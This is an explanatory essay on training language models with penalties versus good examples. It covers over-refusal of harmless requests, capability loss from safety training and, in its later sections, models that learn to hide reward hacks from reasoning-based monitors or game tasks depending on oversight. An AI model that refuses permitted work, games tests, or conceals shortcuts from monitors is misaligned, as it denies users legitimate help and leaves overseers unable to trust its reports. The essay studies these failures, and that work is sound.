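A civics tutor should refuse to write propaganda aimed at particular voters but still explain how elections work. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tried to teach this distinction to Qwen3-8B. They trained it on about 40,000 manipulative political requests, each paired with a refusal the model itself had written when instructed to refuse.

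After four passes through the data, the model refused 84.75% of new requests of this kind, up from 9.47%. Its rate of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, a problem that the rate of unsafe responses doesn't measure.

Adding harmless requests with helpful answers reversed much of the over-refusal. In a version with fewer refusals, XSTest over-refusal was 15.2% when another model wrote the helpful answers, and 5.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote them itself and a classifier checked them. Unsafe responses became slightly more common.

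The researchers also turned harmful requests into pairs on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one it should answer. Adding about 5,000 of the harmless requests to the training data cut needless refusals on new pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. Refusals of the harmful requests in those pairs also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

Whether this change is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is and how common harmful requests are. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, the model makes about seven fewer needless refusals for each additional harmful request it fails to refuse. The change is then worthwhile only if such a failure is less than about seven times as bad as a needless refusal. If only one request in 100 is harmful, that threshold rises to about 685 times.

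López-Ávila and colleagues trained the model to imitate refusals on harmful requests and used a KL penalty on harmless ones to keep it close to the original model. They didn't penalize bad examples either.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

A direct test would be to train several copies of a model, each with a different coefficient on bad examples, and measure how often each refuses harmful and harmless requests. Few, if any, such experiments seem to have been published. In their experiments on refusals, Razin and colleagues changed which pairs the model saw but didn't vary the coefficients.

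OpenAI's safe-completion training comes closer, because it changes which answers earn a low reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes it as an alternative to refusal training, which teaches a model to either answer a request in full or refuse it. Neither response suits dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework from a distance when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when a user asked for the same details more bluntly.

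Safe-completion training starts with SFT on three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, one reward model scores how safe the response is ($s$) and another how helpful it is ($h$), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product,

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A severe violation of OpenAI's policy gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline violation gets an intermediate score. A refusal can still earn a good reward if it gives a reason and suggests something useful.

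To see what this does to a needless refusal, suppose the model gives each of the four answers to the Python question once, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Needless refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Harmful | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

If the algorithm subtracts the average reward, as many do, the needless refusal becomes a bad example, with a penalty two thirds as large as the one for erasing the user's disk. The reward can't fall below zero, so it can't represent one answer as 20 times as bad as another.

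This also means the reward can favor a full answer even when the risk of a violation is high. Suppose a full answer earns 1 if the safety model accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, while a refusal with useful alternatives earns 0.5. The full answer then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a violation is below 50%. In the earlier calculation, which treated harm as 20 times as bad as a needless refusal, the model should refuse when that chance is above 4.8%. A general answer that earns 0.8 with no risk would lower the threshold from 50% to 20%, so the threshold depends heavily on whether the model can produce such answers.

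### Results on dual-use requests

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers judged responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
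|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, an automated grader also rated responses to dual-use requests as safer with safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on these requests by 9 percentage points. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions in the controlled comparison were about equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

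Mistakes also became less serious. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, the safe-completion version gave unsafe answers slightly more often to openly malicious requests about illicit activity.

Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from the automated grader's definition of helpfulness. A plain refusal got the lowest score even when the request was malicious, so a refusal that offered alternatives was bound to score higher. But human reviewers, who compared answers directly, also preferred the safe-completion versions when they weighed safety and helpfulness together.

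Partial answers can still be harmful. When Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses in its tests, it often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case, it wouldn't name a dose for an injection but described specific ways to make the injection safer. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of these answers discouraged drug use, so people may reasonably disagree about which to label bad.

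These results only partly support the idea that which answers are labeled bad matters as much as how heavily those answers are weighted. Safe-completion training changed the demonstrations, the labels and the size of the penalties together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The experiments on political requests had no answers labeled bad. They show that training needs to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but they don't show whether penalizing needless refusals would work better than adding helpful answers.

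### When heavier penalties reduce over-caution

A simple calculation shows how labels and weights could interact. Suppose penalizing one harmful answer raises the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by one unit. Because "kill a Python process" resembles "kill a person", the penalty also raises its tendency to refuse harmless look-alikes by half a unit. Suppose also that penalizing a needless refusal lowers the tendency to refuse harmless requests by one unit and harmful ones by half a unit.

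With $H$ harmful answers, $R$ needless refusals and a coefficient of $w$ on both, the two tendencies change by

$$w\left(H - \tfrac{1}{2}R\right) \text{ for harmful requests}, \qquad w\left(\tfrac{1}{2}H - R\right) \text{ for harmless ones}.$$

The table shows the result for three sets of 1,000 bad examples:

| Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Refusing harmful requests, $w=1$ | Refusing harmless requests, $w=1$ | Refusing harmful requests, $w=2$ | Refusing harmless requests, $w=2$ |
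|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | +850 | +350 | +1,700 | +700 |
| 600 | 400 | +400 | −100 | +800 | −200 |
| 300 | 700 | −50 | −550 | −100 | −1,100 |

Doubling the coefficient makes over-caution worse with the first set. With the second set, doubling it makes the model refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. The third set makes the model too willing to answer harmful requests, and doubling the coefficient makes this worse.

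Both errors become rarer only if the number of needless refusals is between half and twice the number of harmful answers. This range narrows as the two kinds of request become more alike. If 90% of each effect spills over to the other kind, the number of needless refusals has to be within about 11% of the number of harmful answers.

A developer who takes the argument from stakes seriously might put a coefficient of 20 on harmful answers only. In the second set, this would raise the effective weight of harmful answers from 600 to 12,000. The 400 needless refusals would then need a coefficient of at least 15 to keep the model from refusing harmless requests more often.

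In real training, the updates change size as probabilities change, and making a refusal less likely can make a command that doesn't work, such as `python --stop`, more likely instead of one that does. That would still count as an improvement on XSTest. A developer therefore needs a good answer to each harmless request, as well as the refusal to penalize.

Needless refusals may also be hard to find. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 refused 0.09% of harmless requests, or about nine in 10,000. Prompts that merely look dangerous should produce more refusals, and López-Ávila and colleagues generated nearly 12,000 such prompts in 18 categories. Someone has to judge reliably whether each prompt is harmless, and the answer can depend on who will use the model. The data also need similar requests that are harmful, or the model may learn to answer anything containing the word "kill".

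Labeling answers requires a judge that can recognize helpfulness as well as harm. Bianchi and colleagues trained a model to score harmfulness using only conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. The model gave high harm scores to ordinary helpful answers until they added 2,000 helpful examples to its training data. A developer who had used the first version to label the Python answers might have penalized the helpful one.

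### A conjecture about agents

*Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (simeon_c, 2026) conjectures that strong guardrails against misuse might also make AI agents act against their own users, because training a model to withstand determined misuse would make it overreact to anything near a forbidden subject. The conjecture rests on a single incident, in which agents defied simeon_c's cofounder, and the post reports no experiment showing that guardrails were the cause. It proposes testing the idea by giving agents tasks at varying distances from cybersecurity and measuring how often they act against the user. simeon_c predicts a steep rise as the tasks get closer to cybersecurity.

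## Lost capability and hidden misbehavior

Training a model to refuse can also make it worse at unrelated tasks. Researchers call the ability lost through alignment training the alignment tax, or the safety tax when safety training causes the loss. One example is the 22-point drop in KTO's BBH score when bad examples counted double. A penalty can also remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault itself, which no capability benchmark would detect.

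### Measuring the loss

*SAVeR²* (2026), a method for making reasoning models safer, defines the tax by testing a model before and after safety training. If $J(\theta_0)$ is the model's score on reasoning tests beforehand and $J(\theta)$ its score afterward, the change is

$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0).$$

A negative $\Delta$ is a tax of that size.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, but whether the loss is inevitable is an open question. The survey describes work by Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced the damage most but did not eliminate it.

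A difference in scores can be a misleading measure of lost capability. A model can appear to have lost an ability when it has only changed how it formats answers. A test that shows no significant drop may have been too small to detect one.

### A loss that depends on the task

Yuan, who trained a small Qwen model using DPO with an added SFT term, took precautions against both problems. The training pairs were about companies' financial filings. Let $r(y) = \log\rho(y)/|y|$ be the average change in log-probability per token of answer $y$ since training began. The loss is

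$$-\log\sigma\big(0.5\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big) \;-\; 0.5\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}.$$

The first term is DPO with an adjustment for length, and the second rewards the model for keeping the chosen answer likely.

In 378 of the 549 training pairs, the chosen answer was an analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without figures or dates. In the other 171, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. Yuan repeated the training eight times and tested each model on 160 questions per task:

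| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a company's ticker, section and date from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 |
| Write a call to a software tool | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 |
| Sort a request into one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 |

Yuan decided in advance to count an ability as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for the change lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Extraction met this standard, but tool calls narrowly missed it because one interval reached −5.31.

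Measured extraction accuracy depended heavily on the scoring rule. Partway through training, it was 61.6% under exact matching but 98.8% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer. Some capability losses reported elsewhere may also be changes in answer format.

The models did get worse at the sorting task. They chose the wrong one of the five valid categories more and more often, in 26% of cases by the end. They also sometimes invented categories, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", but this became less common late in training.

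### Did the penalties cause it?

The rejected answers, whose fall made up at least 96% of the gap, ended up with tokens that were on average about 1.2 million times less likely than under the reference model. (That is with the compressed weights used in training. With the original weights, the factor was a few hundred.)

The design can't show whether this push caused the lost ability. The 96% figure describes only which probabilities changed, and the damage could have come from any of the updates to the model's weights, including those from the negative gradient, DPO's push up on the chosen answer, and the SFT term. Yuan does not attribute the lost ability to any of them and leaves a run without the SFT term to future work.

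Even that run wouldn't isolate the effect of the negative gradient. Training a copy with SFT alone on the same chosen answers would also help. Most of those answers were long prose, while the sorting task requires a label of a few tokens, so imitating the good examples could plausibly have caused much of the harm.

The timing also doesn't fit a simple pattern of more suppression causing more damage. Sorting accuracy had dropped to 58.7% by the time the gap, as scaled in the loss, was about 3, then recovered slightly to 63.6% while the gap more than doubled.

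The probability of the correct answers also doesn't explain the pattern well. Measured per token, correct tool calls became about 2.8 times less likely and correct categories about 4.3 times less likely, but accuracy fell by 3.5 points on tool calls and 30 points on categories. Yuan suggests that the fixed structure of a tool call may protect it, although three tasks are too few to test this.

Yuan also cites a study by Marco Pollanen in which the size of the gap correlated at −0.91 with a LLaMA model's performance on logic tasks. That study varied $\beta$, so a weaker anchor could have both widened the gap and harmed the model's reasoning.

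### Lost reasoning without any bad examples

Some very large losses come from training that uses no bad examples at all. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They ran SFT on 1,000 examples of safety data, making five passes through them. One dataset paired each harmful request with a fixed, short line of thought and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long reasoning before the response. The reasoning score is an average over three benchmarks of mathematics and science:

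| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then SFT on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Or SFT on long safety reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals removed more of the model's reasoning ability than its reasoning training had added. Because SFT only makes answers more likely, bad examples had an effective weight of zero, and all of the lost ability was due to imitation.

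The long reasoning did less damage but also left the model much less safe. It lowered another model's (LIMO32B's) score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by 8 points without making harmful answers any rarer. A third model, from DeepSeek, lost only 1 point on the same test. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so Huang and colleagues suspected that training on text resembling a model's own does less damage.

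Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that idea. Before running SFT, they had the model rewrite the safety data in its own words. Their model, s1.1-7B, averaged 57.8 on four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks before safety training. These are its scores afterward:

| Safety data | Original wording | Model's own wording |
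|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| Reasoning about written policies | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| Reasoning in three fixed steps | 21.1 | 42.3 |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the loss from short refusals, and the model still gave safe responses 96.3% of the time, down from 99.5% with the original wording. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from training on unfamiliar text. The three-step reasoning did nearly as much damage as the short refusals, so brevity can't be the full explanation. But a model asked to reword a one-line thought may well write a longer one, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of familiar wording from that of length.

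López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar result with over-refusal, where helpful answers worked better when the model had written them itself. Xie and colleagues also report that as few as 10 examples made the model refuse effectively, so a developer may be able to avoid some of the loss by training on much less data.

Neither team penalized harmful answers, so their experiments don't show whether penalties would have reduced capability more or less. *SAVeR²* does use reinforcement learning, after a supervised fine-tuning warm-up, and is intended to improve safety without harming general ability. To measure how the penalties themselves affect capability, a researcher would have to train two copies of a model on the same safe answers and penalize harmful ones in only one copy.

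### When a penalty removes the confession

When a model takes a shortcut, such as special-casing a test so that a broken program passes, its written reasoning often includes a mention of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes the run, which was small and "not part of any production model". During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

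The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it doesn't mean that 61% of the openly discussed hacks disappeared. Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the number grew by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. Silent hacks would then have risen from 112 to about 459 and open ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, so the model had mostly learned to say less about hacking.

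In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, but it doesn't establish that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which reinforcement learning can encourage by itself whenever hacks earn reward.

### What the label has to track

A simple calculation shows when a larger penalty can help. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests half the time, and a shortcut always passes. Passing earns 1 point, and a flag from a monitor costs $c$ points. The monitor flags a share $q$ of silent shortcuts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest attempts. An honest attempt then earns $0.5 - cf$ on average, and a silent shortcut earns $1 - cq$. Honesty pays better only if

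$$c\,(q - f) > 0.5.$$

If the monitor inspects the program, catches 30% of silent shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, any penalty above 2 points is enough. If it only looks for confessions in the reasoning, it flags neither silent shortcuts nor honest attempts, so $q$ and $f$ are both zero and no penalty is large enough. A heavier penalty then only increases the model's incentive to stop confessing.

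So lowering the probability of a bad output helps only if the label depends on the fault itself, not on whether the model discloses it. Extra weight can make up for a monitor that misses many faults at random, but not for one that misses every fault the model doesn't disclose. $q$ can also fall during training, because the shortcuts that survive are the ones the monitor rarely catches. A developer who sets $c$ based on the monitor's performance at the start of training may therefore set it too low.

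Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully solve the problem. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* trained models on toy tasks and penalized them for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, although nobody had penalized the reasoning.

Anthropic has had similar accidents to Google's. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the second such incident there.

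### Learning to look good

Rewarding good examples can fail in the same way. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are honest, 30 take a shortcut openly and 10 take one silently. A grader that detects only open shortcuts approves the other 70 answers, including the 10 silent shortcuts. If the model learns to imitate those 70, silent shortcuts rise from 10% of its answers to about 14%. Penalizing the open shortcuts until they disappear has the same result if their probability is redistributed among the other answers in proportion to how likely each already was.

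In reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers and penalizing bad ones can be equivalent. Scoring approved answers 1 and the others 0 produces the same updates as scoring them 0 and −1, once the average reward is subtracted. Framing the signal as a reward for good behavior doesn't prevent faults that the grader can't detect. Sycophancy is a familiar example, since a model learns to agree with users when its reward model gives agreement higher scores.

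Some models seem to take the grader into account. *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends causally on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success earns points. This finding describes a finished model's behavior, so we can't infer from it whether rewards or penalties taught that behavior.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. That pressure would exist whether training mostly rewarded good answers or penalized bad ones.

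Good examples have an advantage when people write or carefully check them before training. Imitating a fixed set of answers doesn't push a model to look for what the grader overlooks, although the model will copy any fault the checkers missed. A good example can also show the model how to admit a failure, as in "I couldn't fix this, and two tests still fail." Penalizing an admitted shortcut doesn't teach the model to write that sentence, and if the penalty falls on the admission, the model may learn to leave the admission out.
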